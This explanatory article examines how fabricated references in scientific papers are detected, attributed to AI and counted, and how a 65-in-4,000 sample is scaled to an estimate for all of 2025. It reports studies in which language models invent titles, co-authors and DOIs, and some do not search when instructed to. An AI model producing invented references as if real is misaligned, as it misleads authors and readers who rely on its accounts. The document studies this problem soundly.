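| CiteAudit | 149 (5%) | 444 (95%) |

GPT-5.2 rejected nearly half of the genuine references. When Shi and colleagues investigated why such advanced models did badly, they found that the models did not reliably search even when told to. The researchers also could not see where the models got their evidence. Anyone who asks a chatbot which entries in a reference list are real faces the same problem.

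The models behaved very differently in a second test, in which the team mixed 3,586 genuine references with 2,500 fakes made by altering real ones. GPT-5.2 rejected none of the genuine references, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 3,364 (94%). The results of the two tests plainly conflict for these two models, although Shi and colleagues describe them as consistent. A low false-alarm rate on tidy test data is a poor predictor of how a tool will perform on real manuscripts.

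CiteAudit's good results need some caution too, because the same team built the system and the test. *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences*, an article in the technology magazine The Decoder, reports even better results, in which CiteAudit caught all 467 fakes and rejected only 100 genuine references. Those figures no longer match the current version of the paper, which the table above uses.

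Kim and colleagues tested 13 tools on the same references and found that they wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 70.2% of the genuine ones. The tool with the lowest rate, a program that only checks whether a DOI works, caught just 22% of the false references. The other 12 were language models without a search tool. Claude Opus 4.7 was among the best, catching 91% of false references and wrongly flagging 15% of genuine ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 also caught 91% but wrongly flagged 70%.

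These rates varied even for the same model, depending on when it was tested and how the instructions were worded. When the researchers ran Claude Opus 4.7 in May, it wrongly flagged about 7% of the genuine references, half the rate they found in September. Rewording the instructions changed the same model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. A study that relies on a commercial language model may therefore be impossible to repeat exactly, even if it names the model.

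Newer models did better in Li and colleagues' test. Working from PDFs, GPT-5.5 labelled 5% of the genuine references as hallucinated, Claude Opus 4.7 2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 7%. They were less reliable at spotting errors, with GPT-5.5 accepting 9% of the references with a planted error as real and Gemini 3.1 Pro accepting 36%. Better models probably explain some of the drop in false alarms, but the references were also easier to check because they came from computer science, which databases cover well, and the researchers favoured entries with complete details.

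Free reference-checking tools have the same trade-off. In Badalova and Mayr's test, RefChecker missed one of the 33 problematic references but wrongly flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones. HalluCiteChecker wrongly flagged fewer sound references (20) but missed 15 problematic ones.

In the most promising design in these studies, Kim and colleagues used an ordinary program to settle the clear cases and sent only the uncertain ones to a language model with a search tool. The best combination caught 99% of the false references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the genuine ones. But they developed the program alongside the test, so they treat this performance as an upper limit on what to expect elsewhere.

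### Small error rates in a large sample

Even a false-alarm rate of a few percent produces many false flags across thousands of papers. Suppose that each of the 4,000 papers in Nature's sample had 40 references, for a total of 160,000. If the software wrongly flagged 1% of the genuine ones, it would produce about 1,600 false flags.

If 1% of genuine references are falsely flagged, about 33% of papers with 40 genuine references would have at least one false flag, because the chance of having none is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. The table gives the same calculation for other rates.

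| False-alarm rate per reference | False flags in 160,000 references | Papers with at least one false flag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 160 | about 157 (4%) |
| 1% | 1,600 | about 1,320 (33%) |
| 5% | 8,000 | about 3,490 (87%) |

False flags would cluster in papers that cite many old, foreign or non-academic works, so fewer papers would have one than if the flags were spread evenly. The number of flags to check would stay the same. At five minutes each, checking 1,600 false flags would take about 133 hours.

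Few of the flags would be correct. If the sample contained 100 fabricated references and the software caught 90, a false-alarm rate of 1% would bring the total to about 1,690 flags, of which only about one in 19 would be correct. In practice, the computing education audit had a similar result. It began with 464 candidates and confirmed 30 hallucinated references, about one in 15, after checking by hand.

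Kim and colleagues make a more optimistic calculation. Assuming that 2% of references are hallucinated, they find that one in every six to ten flags from the best of the 13 tools is correct. In the example above, the share of hallucinated references is 100 in 160,000, or about 0.06%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of their best tools by this measure, catches 48% of false references and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones. On the Nature sample, it would produce about 48 correct flags and 8,000 false ones, so about one flag in 170 would be correct.

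Nature's team could not have reached 65 papers by counting everything a tool of this quality flagged. Either Veracity produced far fewer false alarms than the tools in these tests, or the later steps removed many flags. The number of references Veracity flagged would help show which, but neither Morley nor the outside accounts give it.

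## Judging whether AI produced the error

A failed search shows that a reference has no record, but not whether a person or an AI made the mistake. People cite nonexistent papers too, partly because they copy references from other papers' lists. Tay cites a 2003 estimate by Simkin and Roychowdhury that only about 20% of people who cite a paper have read it. Most of the others probably copied the reference, along with any errors in it.

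Google Scholar can help such errors spread. When it can't link a reference to a document, it sometimes creates a bare record for the missing work, which then collects citations like any other. Tay notes that some library systems offer to order these works on loan. An author in 2025 could therefore have found a record of a nonexistent paper without using AI and cited it in good faith. If a chatbot invented that paper for someone else's article in 2024, AI produced the error even though the 2025 author didn't use AI.

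The timing of the increase suggests that AI is its main cause. Because journals take 100 to 200 days to publish a submission, the *Lancet* team expected papers written with chatbots to start appearing in its archive around mid-2024. Fabricated references rose steeply that year. But according to CIDRAP, the team also said that busier paper mills and changes in which journals the archive covers may have contributed. The trend across millions of papers also can't establish what caused a particular bad reference.

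### The 20,000 generated papers

Grounded AI classified the errors in the published papers using what it had learned from its 20,000 ChatGPT papers. According to Morley, those ChatGPT papers came from ChatGPT's API, which lets software send requests to a model and collect the answers in bulk.

Generated papers are useful because no person typed their references, so every error in the references comes from the model. The cause is rarely certain in published papers, since few authors explain how they compiled their reference lists.

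However, an error is characteristic of AI only if people seldom make it, and generated papers alone can't show that. Grounded AI would also need a set of human errors, for example from papers published before ChatGPT. Morley doesn't mention such a set, though the company may have used one. Morley also doesn't name the models, give the instructions they received or say how often the classification was right. Grounded AI could have measured the software's accuracy by holding back some of the generated papers, mixing them with old papers and counting how many errors the software assigned to the wrong cause.

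It is also unclear how the classification affected the final count. Misclassifications would have done little harm if the team used the classification only to decide which papers to look at first, but they could have changed the number of confirmed papers if the team dropped those whose errors looked human.

### How strongly an error points to AI

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a particular kind of error points to AI. It compares how common the error is among the faulty references that models produce and among those that people produce:

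Likelihood ratio = share of AI's faulty references with this error ÷ share of people's faulty references with this error

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 60% of AI's faulty references have a title that matches no real work, compared with 3% of people's. The likelihood ratio is 20, so a nonexistent title is strong evidence of AI. Suppose also that only the page numbers are wrong in 10% of AI's faulty references and 40% of people's. That ratio is 0.25, so an error only in the page numbers is evidence of a human mistake.

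The probability that AI produced an error also depends on the share of all faulty references that come from AI. Suppose that of 1,000 faulty references in 2025 papers, 100 come from AI and 900 from people. Then 60 of the AI references and 27 of the human ones have nonexistent titles, so despite the high likelihood ratio, AI produced only 60 of the 87, or 69%.

The next table shows what happens when one assumption changes at a time.

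| Assumption | AI's faulty references with nonexistent titles | People's faulty references with nonexistent titles | Likelihood ratio | Nonexistent titles that come from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60% | 3% | 20 | 69% |
| People make this error less often | 60% | 1% | 60 | 87% |
| People make this error more often | 60% | 10% | 6 | 40% |
| Authors used models that seldom invent titles | 10% | 3% | 3.3 | 27% |
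| Half of all faulty references come from AI | 60% | 3% | 20 | 95% |

The human rate has a large effect because it is small and the formula divides by it. Raising it from 1% to 10% lowers AI's share of nonexistent titles from 87% to 40%. Running the same checks on papers from, say, 2019 would give an estimate of this rate, much as Zhao and colleagues got their baseline from older papers.

The fourth row shows the risk of generating the comparison papers with the wrong model. Suppose the 20,000 papers came from a model that often invents titles, but the researchers who wrote the published papers used models that rarely do. Anyone relying on the generated papers would conclude that 69% of nonexistent titles came from AI, when the true figure was 27%.

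### What models get wrong

Two experiments from 2026 show how much the errors depend on the model and the task. In the larger one, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 passages from published biomedical papers (*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, 2026). Fifty of the removed references were fabrications the team had already found in print, and 19 were real. They then asked 26 models from eight developers to supply the missing references without a search tool, and looked for each title the models gave in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar.

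Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a work that the team could not find. Another 30.9% named a real paper with a working identifier, and 12.0% named a real paper without one. In the remaining 1.7%, the model declined to give a reference.

Fabrication rates varied widely between models. Ministral 3B, a small model, fabricated references 98.4% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, partly because it declined about half of the requests. Of the references it did give, 21.3% were fabricated. The five models released in 2026 had a combined rate of 35.3%.

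Even when a model named a real paper with a working identifier, it often got the authors wrong. The journal was correct in 97.1% of these references and the year in 95.8%, but the author list in only 51.7%. Typically the first author was right and the model had invented the rest. This could be a useful sign of AI, because someone copying a reference from the paper itself is unlikely to make that mistake.

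But the sign is much weaker in newer models, including those behind ChatGPT. GPT-4o, which was available to people writing papers published in 2025, gave the correct authors for 29.8% of the real papers it identified. The later GPT-5.5 did so for 68.4%. If Grounded AI used only the newest model available in early 2026, the papers it generated probably contained fewer invented names than authors' tools would have produced.

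If a model is given the sentence that a suspicious reference supports and doesn't produce the same reference, that is no evidence that a person wrote it. When Topaz and colleagues tried this with the 50 known fabrications, the models almost always produced something different. On a scale from 0 to 1, the new titles had an average similarity of only 0.34 to the old ones. The result also suggests that when the same nonexistent title appears in two papers, one author probably copied it from the other or from a common source.

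Many authors give a chatbot the easier task of writing out the reference for a paper they have already chosen. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, tested this using BibTeX, a text format that stores the parts of a reference in labelled fields. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with web search, the title and lead author of 931 real papers and asked for a BibTeX entry for each.

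The models filled in 83.6% of the fields correctly, but only 50.9% of the entries were entirely correct. They did best on highly cited papers from 2010 to 2022, with 92.7% of fields correct, and worst on papers from 2025 and 2026, with 65.0%.

Most of the errors looked like ordinary carelessness. Of all fields, 10.1% were missing, especially issue numbers and DOIs, while the models invented only 1.8%. Of the 1,372 entries with an error, 895 had one or two faulty fields. In 14 entries, the model had taken at least three fields from the wrong source, usually a different paper. The other 463 had several errors of mixed kinds.

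Invented co-authors were also much rarer than in the 26-model test. Only about 4% of the entries had the right first author but extra or substituted names after it. Web search probably explains part of the difference, but the task was easier too, since it specified which paper to describe. A classifier trained to detect invented titles and co-authors would miss most of the errors in this experiment.

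Rao and Callison-Burch also found that errors tend to occur together. When the journal or conference was wrong, the DOI was wrong 98% of the time. Multiplying the likelihood ratios of several clues is valid only if the clues are independent. Suppose a wrong journal and a wrong DOI each have a ratio of 5. If nearly every reference with a wrong journal also has a wrong DOI, whether a person or a model wrote it, their combined ratio is little more than 5, rather than the 25 that multiplying would give.

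These findings may date quickly. *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news article by Губайловский from November 2026, describes a Stanford study that repeated 50 well-known tests of language models on 20 models released since mid-2024. Almost half of the reported weaknesses had practically disappeared after an average of 16 months, and the newest models hardly ever invented references. This is much better than the 35.3% above, perhaps because the prompts differed or some of the models were newer.

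The relevant models for the Nature analysis are those that authors used before their papers came out. If publication took 100 to 200 days from submission, journals would have received most of the 2025 papers between about June 2024 and September 2025. A good comparison set would include models from that period, including some from companies other than OpenAI, because not every author uses ChatGPT.

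### One hundred hallucinated citations from NeurIPS

Errors in real papers show what authors failed to catch. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) sorted the 100 citations that GPTZero had judged to be hallucinated in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025. Of these, 66 seemed entirely invented. One credited an article on avatars to "John Smith and Jane Doe".

Another 27 references mixed real and false details. For example, one cited a real paper on testing AI reasoning but left out two authors, added another and named the wrong conference. Four had a working identifier that led to an unrelated paper, and one credited a plausible title to a researcher who may be real but never published it. The last two were unfinished templates, one of which listed its author as "Firstname Lastname and Others".

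About half of the 53 papers had only one such citation, so an investigator would often have only one reference to judge from. Four papers had four or more, and one of them had 13. Ansari takes the low counts to mean that most authors used AI lightly, to polish or fill gaps. But they may equally have used it heavily and removed most of the bad references.

Ansari's method required a main and a secondary label for each of the 100 citations, which largely explains the finding that every one combined several kinds of error. Ansari also did all the labelling alone. For judging causes, it matters more that GPTZero had already attributed these citations to AI and that Ansari had no human errors for comparison. The study therefore describes suspected AI errors but doesn't measure how often people make the same ones.

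One of the 100 references, to a nonexistent article on depth estimation, may have come from another paper. An early version of a preprint about endoscopy cited the same article before its authors corrected the error. Ansari suggests that a language model learned the false reference from the preprint and repeated it. But a person copying the reference would have produced the same result, and that explanation seems more likely. Tay doubts that such rare errors much influence what models generate, and the 26 models in the biomedical test seldom repeated known fabrications.

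The table below shows how each kind of error can arise. The last column is a rough judgement, because none of these studies measured how often people make each error.

| Error | How a model can produce it | How a person can produce it | Strength as evidence of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent title with a plausible journal and authors | Generates every part | Merges two papers, copies a false reference or invents one | Strong, unless the same title appears in earlier papers |
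| Real paper with the right first author and invented co-authors | Generates the names after the first | Copies someone else's faulty reference | Strong |
| Real title with the identifier of an unrelated paper | Generates a number in the right format | Pastes the wrong identifier | Moderate |
| Template text such as "Firstname Lastname" | Leaves a template unfilled | Leaves a template unfilled | Moderate |
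| Missing issue number or wrong pages | Omits or misreports a detail | Omits or mistypes a detail | Weak |

### Fabrication without intent

Even strong evidence that AI produced a reference does not show that the author meant to deceive anyone. On July 6, 2026, PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, retracted a September 2025 commentary about immune tissue around the ageing brain. 李 and 梅 (2026), in *谁的锅？*, a Chinese-language article on the case, report that most of the commentary's dozen or more references could not be found in public databases.

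The authors said they had started with PubMed IDs, the numbers PubMed assigns to the papers it lists. They asked Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to turn the numbers into formatted references and did not check the result. The journal also objected to a figure they had made with generative AI.

The explanation is technically plausible. Software can use a PubMed ID to look up a paper's details, but a language model that skips the lookup can't tell the title or authors from the digits alone. It can still generate a reference that suits the topic. If the authors' account is accurate, they chose real papers and the tool replaced them with false ones. Their original list of IDs would be a good test, because anyone could look up the papers and see whether they support the text.

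Several authors accused of fabrication have given similar explanations that blame a formatting tool, though they have an obvious reason to do so. Retraction Watch's *Controversial comet theory struck by two new retractions* (2026) quotes an author who regretted the "unfortunate decision to rely on AI" when formatting citations. In Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference*, another author says they asked ChatGPT only to make sure the references had no mistakes.

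Other authors deny using AI or fabricating anything. According to Lundagård's *AI use suspected in Lund University doctoral thesis*, a researcher whose thesis had 14 fabricated references was reprimanded for misconduct despite saying no AI was involved. Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (2026) reports another Swedish case, in which a professor accused of having hallucinated references in a book blamed "ordinary editing mistakes". The national misconduct committee dismissed the case.

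A Dutch court case shows that investigators can misjudge what AI did even when they are right that someone used it. Examiners found three references in a student's thesis that were missing from its bibliography and concluded that AI had made them up. Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* reports that the judge searched for them and found a relevant source for each, by the named author and from the right year. The judge accepted the student's explanation that ChatGPT had garbled the bibliography.

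Authors' intentions do not affect the count of affected papers, but cases like these make it harder to learn the signs of AI from papers that ChatGPT wrote in full. To recognise the errors in the PNAS commentary, Grounded AI would also have needed examples of reference lists that a model had reformatted from identifiers or rough notes. Morley does not say whether the 20,000 papers included any such lists.

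## Confirming the flagged papers by hand

After software flags a reference, a person has to decide whether the cited work exists, but outsiders know little about how Nature and Grounded AI did this. The Slop describes the 65 papers as "confirmed to contain at least one invalid reference". A later Slop article, *97 million citations scanned fake references surged 12 fold*, refers to citations of papers that "appeared not to exist". Neither article says who checked the papers, which databases they searched or how many flagged papers they cleared. Morley's post does not mention a manual check.

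"Confirmed" most naturally means that a person searched for at least one of the paper's references and found no real work that it could describe. A paper with one such reference then counts the same as a paper with thirteen, so a checker can stop at the first. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) took this shortcut in *HalluCitation Matters* with 17,842 papers from computational linguistics conferences. It saves a lot of work, but the resulting count of papers can't be converted into a count of fabricated references.

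Checking by hand is slow, even with shortcuts. For *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) needed 16 people and about a month to check 2,530 flagged references from computer science papers, or about an hour of one person's time per reference if they worked on nothing else. GPTZero had a smaller job, with a sample of 300 manuscripts submitted to the AI conference ICLR. The share of flags that manual checks confirmed varied enormously between studies.

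| Study | Flagged by software | Confirmed by people | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 90 papers | 50 papers | 56% |
| Xu and colleagues | 2,530 references | 739 references | 29% |
| Sakai and colleagues | 2,950 papers | 295 papers | 10% |
| *Testing Our Foundations* | 464 references | 30 references | 6% |
| *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* | 326 references | 13 references | 4% |

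A low share may only mean that the team flagged anything slightly doubtful and left the checkers to do the rest.

### How to check one reference

Published studies use much the same searches, though in different orders. Arandjelović (2026), in *Against Moral Panic and Citation Fiction*, used them on a commentary about doping in sport and concluded that four of the six references behind one medical claim were invented. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, used them on 176 references that GPT-4o had generated. Their steps, with a few from other studies, combine into this procedure:

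1. Read the reference in the published paper, because the software's copy may be garbled.
2. Resolve the DOI, if there is one, and compare the title and authors on the page it leads to with those in the reference.
3. Search for the exact title in Google Scholar, a general search engine and the main databases for the field. Then search for a few distinctive words from it, in case the title contains a mistake.
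4. Open the cited volume and issue on the journal's website and see what is on the cited pages.
5. Look through the authors' publications for a similar work.
6. Record the verdict, the searches and the closest real work.

Reading the published paper first can prevent unnecessary checking. *Testing Our Foundations* examined 828 references whose listed authors seemed wrong and found that 229 were correct in the PDF and wrong only in the publisher's data file.

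A DOI is quick to test but seldom shows on its own whether a reference is real. In Linardon and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o supplied DOIs for 33 of the references it fabricated, of which 21 led to unrelated articles and 12 did not work. A DOI or similar identifier can also lead to a paper on the right subject when the reference is false. Two of the fabricated references in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* had a real paper's arXiv number but altered titles and authors. A checker who clicked the link and saw a familiar topic could easily have passed them.

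A title search confirms a reference only if it finds the work itself, or a library's or publisher's record of it. When Arandjelović searched Google for the exact titles of the suspicious references, the only result each time was the commentary that cited them. A Google Scholar entry alone is not enough, since it may come from another paper's reference list. Kathryn Weber-Boer, of the research data company Digital Science, thinks the *Lancet* audit probably missed some fabricated references for this reason, according to The Slop.

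Opening the cited issue gives the firmest evidence because a journal issue has a complete table of contents, while a database may lack some papers. If another article occupies the cited pages, the reference is wrong as printed. The work might still exist elsewhere, so the title and author searches are also necessary.

### Three of Morley's examples

Three references in Morley's trade article show how these tests work together. It is not known whether any of them comes from the 65 papers.

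The reference to "Momentum-space topology in materials" has no DOI, so a checker would start with the title. No paper with that title appears in *Nature Communications*, which proves that the reference is wrong as printed. Nothing closely matches it elsewhere either, so it is unlikely that the authors cited a real paper but named the wrong journal. Morley lists a similar case from a 2025 Taylor & Francis paper, which cites a supposed review of hearing loss in kidney patients on pages 11 to 21 of a 2022 issue of the *Journal of Nephrology*. Such exact details make it easy to disprove a false reference, even though they make it look careful.

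The thyroid reference has a working DOI that leads to a different article. The DOI looks right because it contains "cncy", an abbreviation of *Cancer Cytopathology*. By itself, the mismatch proves only that the DOI does not belong to the cited paper. An author could have found a real paper and pasted the wrong DOI. The evidence for fabrication is that Morley could not find the paper at all. A reader could check this by looking at page 848 of volume 128, issue 12.

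The DOI in the tooth-bleaching reference does not work, but the paper is real and appeared in *Clinical Oral Investigations* in 2022. A dead DOI therefore does not prove that a cited paper doesn't exist. Morley notes that a DOI can also become obsolete when a publication changes hands. In other cases, the author copied the identifier correctly but it was never registered. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* describes two such references, with numbers beginning 10.5555 that the ACM Digital Library, a large computing archive, displays as DOIs. References like these are corrupted at worst, and a paper whose only fault is citing a dead DOI should not count as affected.

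### Real titles with the wrong authors

Careful checkers can find the same records and still disagree about a reference. The reference to the fat-cell study in *Diabetes* has the right title, journal and pages, but three researchers who had nothing to do with the study appear as its authors. The verdict depends on the rule:

- Xu and colleagues looked only for the title, so they would accept it.
- Sakai and colleagues rejected a reference to a recognisable paper only if at least two main details were wrong, such as the authors and the journal. They would probably accept it too.
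- Linardon and colleagues required a close match of both title and authors, so they would call it fabricated.
- *Testing Our Foundations* counted references with invented authorship, so it would be on that study's list of hallucinated references.

Changing the rule for what counts as a fabricated reference can more than halve the count. Of the 30 references that *Testing Our Foundations* confirmed, 17 had a real title with some false authors, and 13 described a work that the researchers could not find.

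The choice of rule may matter less for a count of papers. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, 2026) checked 353 papers from high-performance computing conferences. It found 13 that cited a title missing from the place cited, and 15 with a reference whose listed authors were mostly wrong. The two numbers are close partly because a wholly invented reference meets both tests. If Nature's sample was similar, the unknown rule behind the 65 papers may not have changed the total much, but 353 papers from one small field are weak evidence for that.

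### Works that are hard to find

A checker may mistake a genuine work for a fabrication because it is hard to find. Articles in regional journals are a common example, because the large databases cover them poorly. Of the 326 doubtful references in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, 19 were real publications missing from every database the software searched. A checker should try national databases before giving up. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, a study of medical chatbots, used PubMed, Crossref and Google Scholar, then CNKI, a large Chinese database.

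When a reference gives a translated title, the volume and page numbers are more useful than the title for checking it. A German article has the same volume and pages whatever language its title appears in, so the checker can look it up in the journal issue. The year also stays the same, as do the authors' names, apart from differences in spelling.

Books can't be checked against a journal issue, so Linardon and colleagues searched WorldCat, a combined catalogue of libraries around the world. WorldCat is good for checking whether a book exists but less useful for checking a single chapter. For that, the checker needs the book's table of contents, which may mean a trip to a library.

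Web pages are the hardest references to check because they disappear. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that a quarter of web pages from 2013 to 2023 are no longer accessible, so dead links are normal even in an honest reference list. A saved copy in a web archive can prove that a page existed, but the lack of a copy is only weak evidence that it didn't. Bienz and colleagues left websites and blogs out of their count because nobody could show that a missing page had never existed. They counted a reference only if they could search the journal or proceedings it named.

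They also found the opposite problem, a title match that was probably not good evidence that the cited paper existed. The paper was not in the place cited, but its exact title appeared on ResearchGate, where researchers can upload papers without review, above an unfinished text with empty figures. The upload date was the submission deadline of the conference whose paper cited it, and the same profile later added 40 similar papers. Bienz and colleagues classed the reference as fully mysterious, their term for a citation with no real counterpart, though a checker who relied on the title search would have cleared it.

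### Doubtful verdicts and second opinions

If checkers can choose only "real" or "fabricated", they must guess about works they can neither find nor rule out. Shi and colleagues told checkers to label a reference hallucinated if they found no matching record, so a real article in an obscure journal could be counted as fake. Sakai and colleagues instead gave papers the benefit of the doubt, which protects innocent authors but lowers the count.

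A third verdict, "undetermined", avoids guessing whether an unresolved reference is fabricated and lets readers see how much such references could change the result. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* left four references unresolved. The fabrication rate was 0.14% without them and would be 0.19% if all four were fabricated. The study also recorded failed lookups separately, since a database's failure to respond is not evidence about whether the cited work exists.

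The same could be done with Nature's sample. If the team had set aside 20 undetermined papers, for example, the result would range from 65 to 85 papers, or 1.6% to 2.1%. No outside account mentions any undetermined papers, so it is unclear whether there were none or whether the checkers counted them as confirmed or cleared.

A second checker is useful because people can disagree about how to classify a reference. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, two reviewers independently sorted 157 chatbot citations into five categories, including "verifiable" and "fabricated". They agreed on 80.9% and disagreed on about 30 citations. Their kappa was 0.702, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They settled the disagreements by going back to the databases.

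The second person also needs to see some of the cleared references. In *Testing Our Foundations*, a second reviewer checked only the references for which the first search found nothing credible. That guards against false accusations, but if the first reviewer mistook a similar paper for the cited one, nobody would notice.

False accusations can harm authors. In 2026, ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference, rejected more than 100 already accepted papers because they cited nonexistent works. Software had flagged the references, and senior organisers then reviewed every flag. The organisers acknowledged that some authors may already have made travel plans. An author in that position would want more than one person to have confirmed that a reference was false.

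Publishing the list of affected papers lets others check it. Sakai and colleagues printed theirs in an appendix, and Badalova and Mayr released their verdict on each of the 104 references they checked. Bienz and colleagues withheld the names of papers and conferences to avoid implicating anyone, which is considerate but means readers have to trust the count. A good compromise is to publish each suspicious reference with the searches that failed to find it, so that an author who has the missing work can produce it.

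A reader asked how the 17.0% in the first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* fitted with the paper's other numbers. The author went back to the archived data and traced the 939 references that the software had labelled as phantoms. At least 652 led to the cited work, and none was a confirmed fabrication. The mistake would have been much harder to uncover without the archive, which is a strong argument for openness. The five publishers evidently know which of their papers Nature's team flagged, since they promised to investigate, but none of the outside accounts mentions a public list of the 65.

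### From 464 candidates to 30 hallucinated references

*Testing Our Foundations*, the computing education study from September 2026, describes its checks in far more detail than outside accounts describe Nature's. The researchers obtained 113,588 references from 5,225 works published since 2021. Software matched 39,620 of these to a paper in the ACM Digital Library and found no match there for the other 73,968.

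Of the 464 candidates, 225 were linked references that had a real paper's title but serious errors in the author list. The other 239 had no matching title in Semantic Scholar. The researchers found these among 904 unlinked references they had selected for seeming to cite a computing education journal or conference.

The researchers then searched for each candidate online. They called a reference hallucinated only if repeated searches found no valid record of it and it contained demonstrably false information. References that only left something out did not count, such as one that listed four of the six authors on a brain-imaging study of programmers. Missing authors were by far the most common author error, so a cruder test would have counted many more candidates as hallucinated.

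Only 30 references remained, in 14 papers, one of which had seven. All 14 papers date from 2025 or 2026, although the search went back to 2021. This supports the strict rule, because if the researchers had been mistaking ordinary sloppiness for fabrication, they should have found some cases in the earlier years too.

The researchers call their count a conservative lower bound. The rule is one reason, but how they selected candidates probably matters more. Of the 73,968 unlinked references, they examined only those that seemed to cite their own field. A fabricated reference to a psychology journal would have been among the 73,064 they did not check.

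### Why hand-checking cannot find missed papers

Nature's team faced the same limit if, as seems likely, people checked only papers that the software had flagged. Suppose that 100 of the 4,000 papers are affected, and the software flags 70 of them along with 1,000 sound papers. Checkers who made no mistakes would clear the 1,000 sound papers and confirm the 70, but they would miss the other 30 because nobody would have checked the 2,930 unflagged papers.

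More careful checking can't add those 30 to the count, and clearing doubtful cases lowers it further. Only a wrongly confirmed paper can inflate it, and a strict rule makes that rare. If all 65 confirmations are right, at least 65 papers in the sample are affected.

The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* is an extreme example. Checking all 939 flagged references by hand would have confirmed no fabrications, and the checker might have concluded that the 50 papers contained none. The later audit found 13 fabricated references in the same papers, including nine in papers from which the original software had failed to extract any references.

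Reviewing more than the most suspicious references helps find fabricated ones. In the later audit, the software's first pass put 49 references in the categories most suggestive of fabrication, but these included only five of the 13 fabricated references. The author found the other eight, which looked like slightly inaccurate references to real papers, by also reviewing 277 partial matches.

Sakai and colleagues found that all ten papers with nine or more flagged references were affected, compared with about 5% of papers with a single flag. Checking only the papers with more than one flag would have cut the work from 2,950 papers to 694, but it would have missed 123 of the 295 affected papers (42%) because so many papers had a single flag.

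None of the outside accounts of Nature's analysis mentions a check of papers that the software did not flag.

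## From 65 papers to an estimate for all of 2025

The reported total takes one division and one multiplication:

65 ÷ 4,000 = 0.01625, or 1.625%

1.625% × 7,000,000 = 113,750

The sample had slightly more than 4,000 papers, so the real rate is slightly lower. The Slop gives the total as "more than 110,000", which fits any sample of up to about 4,130 papers. The calculations below use 4,000, which gives a total of about 114,000.

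The multiplication is valid only if the 4,000 papers are representative of the seven million and the team found every affected paper among them. Neither is likely to be exactly true. The resulting errors differ greatly in size, and the easiest one to calculate is among the smaller ones.

### The range that chance allows

Even a random sample rarely matches the literature exactly. If the true rate were 1.625%, one sample of 4,000 papers might contain 57 affected papers and the next 73. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the team's count.

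The simplest textbook formula adds and subtracts the same margin on either side of the observed rate, and here it gives 1.23% to 2.02%. It works poorly for rare events, because it calculates the margin as if the observed rate were the true one. A better choice is the Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. It includes every true rate at which the observed count would not be very surprising:

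(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.01625), n is the sample size (4,000) and z is 1.96, the value for a 95% interval. The midpoint is (0.01625 + 0.00048) ÷ 1.00096, or 0.0167. The margin is 1.96 × 0.00201 ÷ 1.00096, or 0.0039. The interval runs from about 1.28% to 2.07%, or 89,000 to 145,000 affected papers out of seven million publications.

If the true rate were 1.28%, the low end of the range, samples of 4,000 papers would contain 51 affected papers on average, with a standard deviation of about 7, so 65 would be unusually high. If it were 2.07%, the high end, the average would be 83 and the standard deviation about 9, so 65 would be just as unusually low.

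This calculation assumes that the team drew each paper separately. If it took many papers from each of a few journals, the 4,000 might provide only as much information as 2,000 drawn separately. The interval would then widen to 1.16% to 2.28%, or 81,000 to 160,000 papers.

The interval also doesn't account for any error that a larger sample would not reduce, such as affected papers that the software missed, real works that the checkers wrongly judged to be fabricated, differences between the five publishers and the rest, or a wrong figure for the year's output.

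### How many publications there were

The outside accounts give no source for the figure of roughly seven million. Other counts of a year's publications range from 2.6 million to 10.1 million, depending mainly on what the database includes.

The *OA Dashboard* from STM, a trade association of academic publishers, counts 4.2 million journal articles, reviews and conference papers for 2025. For 2024, *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (Gray, 2025) puts the number of articles in Web of Science, a selective index of journals, at around 2.6 million.

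Gray's main analysis used Dimensions, a much broader database, and found that 731,471 more articles than expected contained words typical of AI writing. This surplus was 12.2% of the year's articles, which implies a total of about 6.0 million. That total includes research and review articles but not conference papers, preprints, books or book chapters.

*The State of Papers, Retractions, and Preprints* (Saqr, 2025) gives the highest count, 10.12 million Crossref records for 2024. Saqr filtered the records only by date, so the total includes every type of document. A study published first as a preprint and then as a journal article can count twice.

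The table applies the sample's rate to each count.

| Count | Publications | Affected papers at 1.625% | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Science articles, 2024 | 2.6 million | 42,000 | 33,000 to 54,000 |
| STM's count, 2025 | 4.2 million | 68,000 | 54,000 to 87,000 |
| Dimensions articles, 2024 | 6.0 million | 98,000 | 77,000 to 124,000 |
| The reported figure, 2025 | 7 million | 114,000 | 89,000 to 145,000 |
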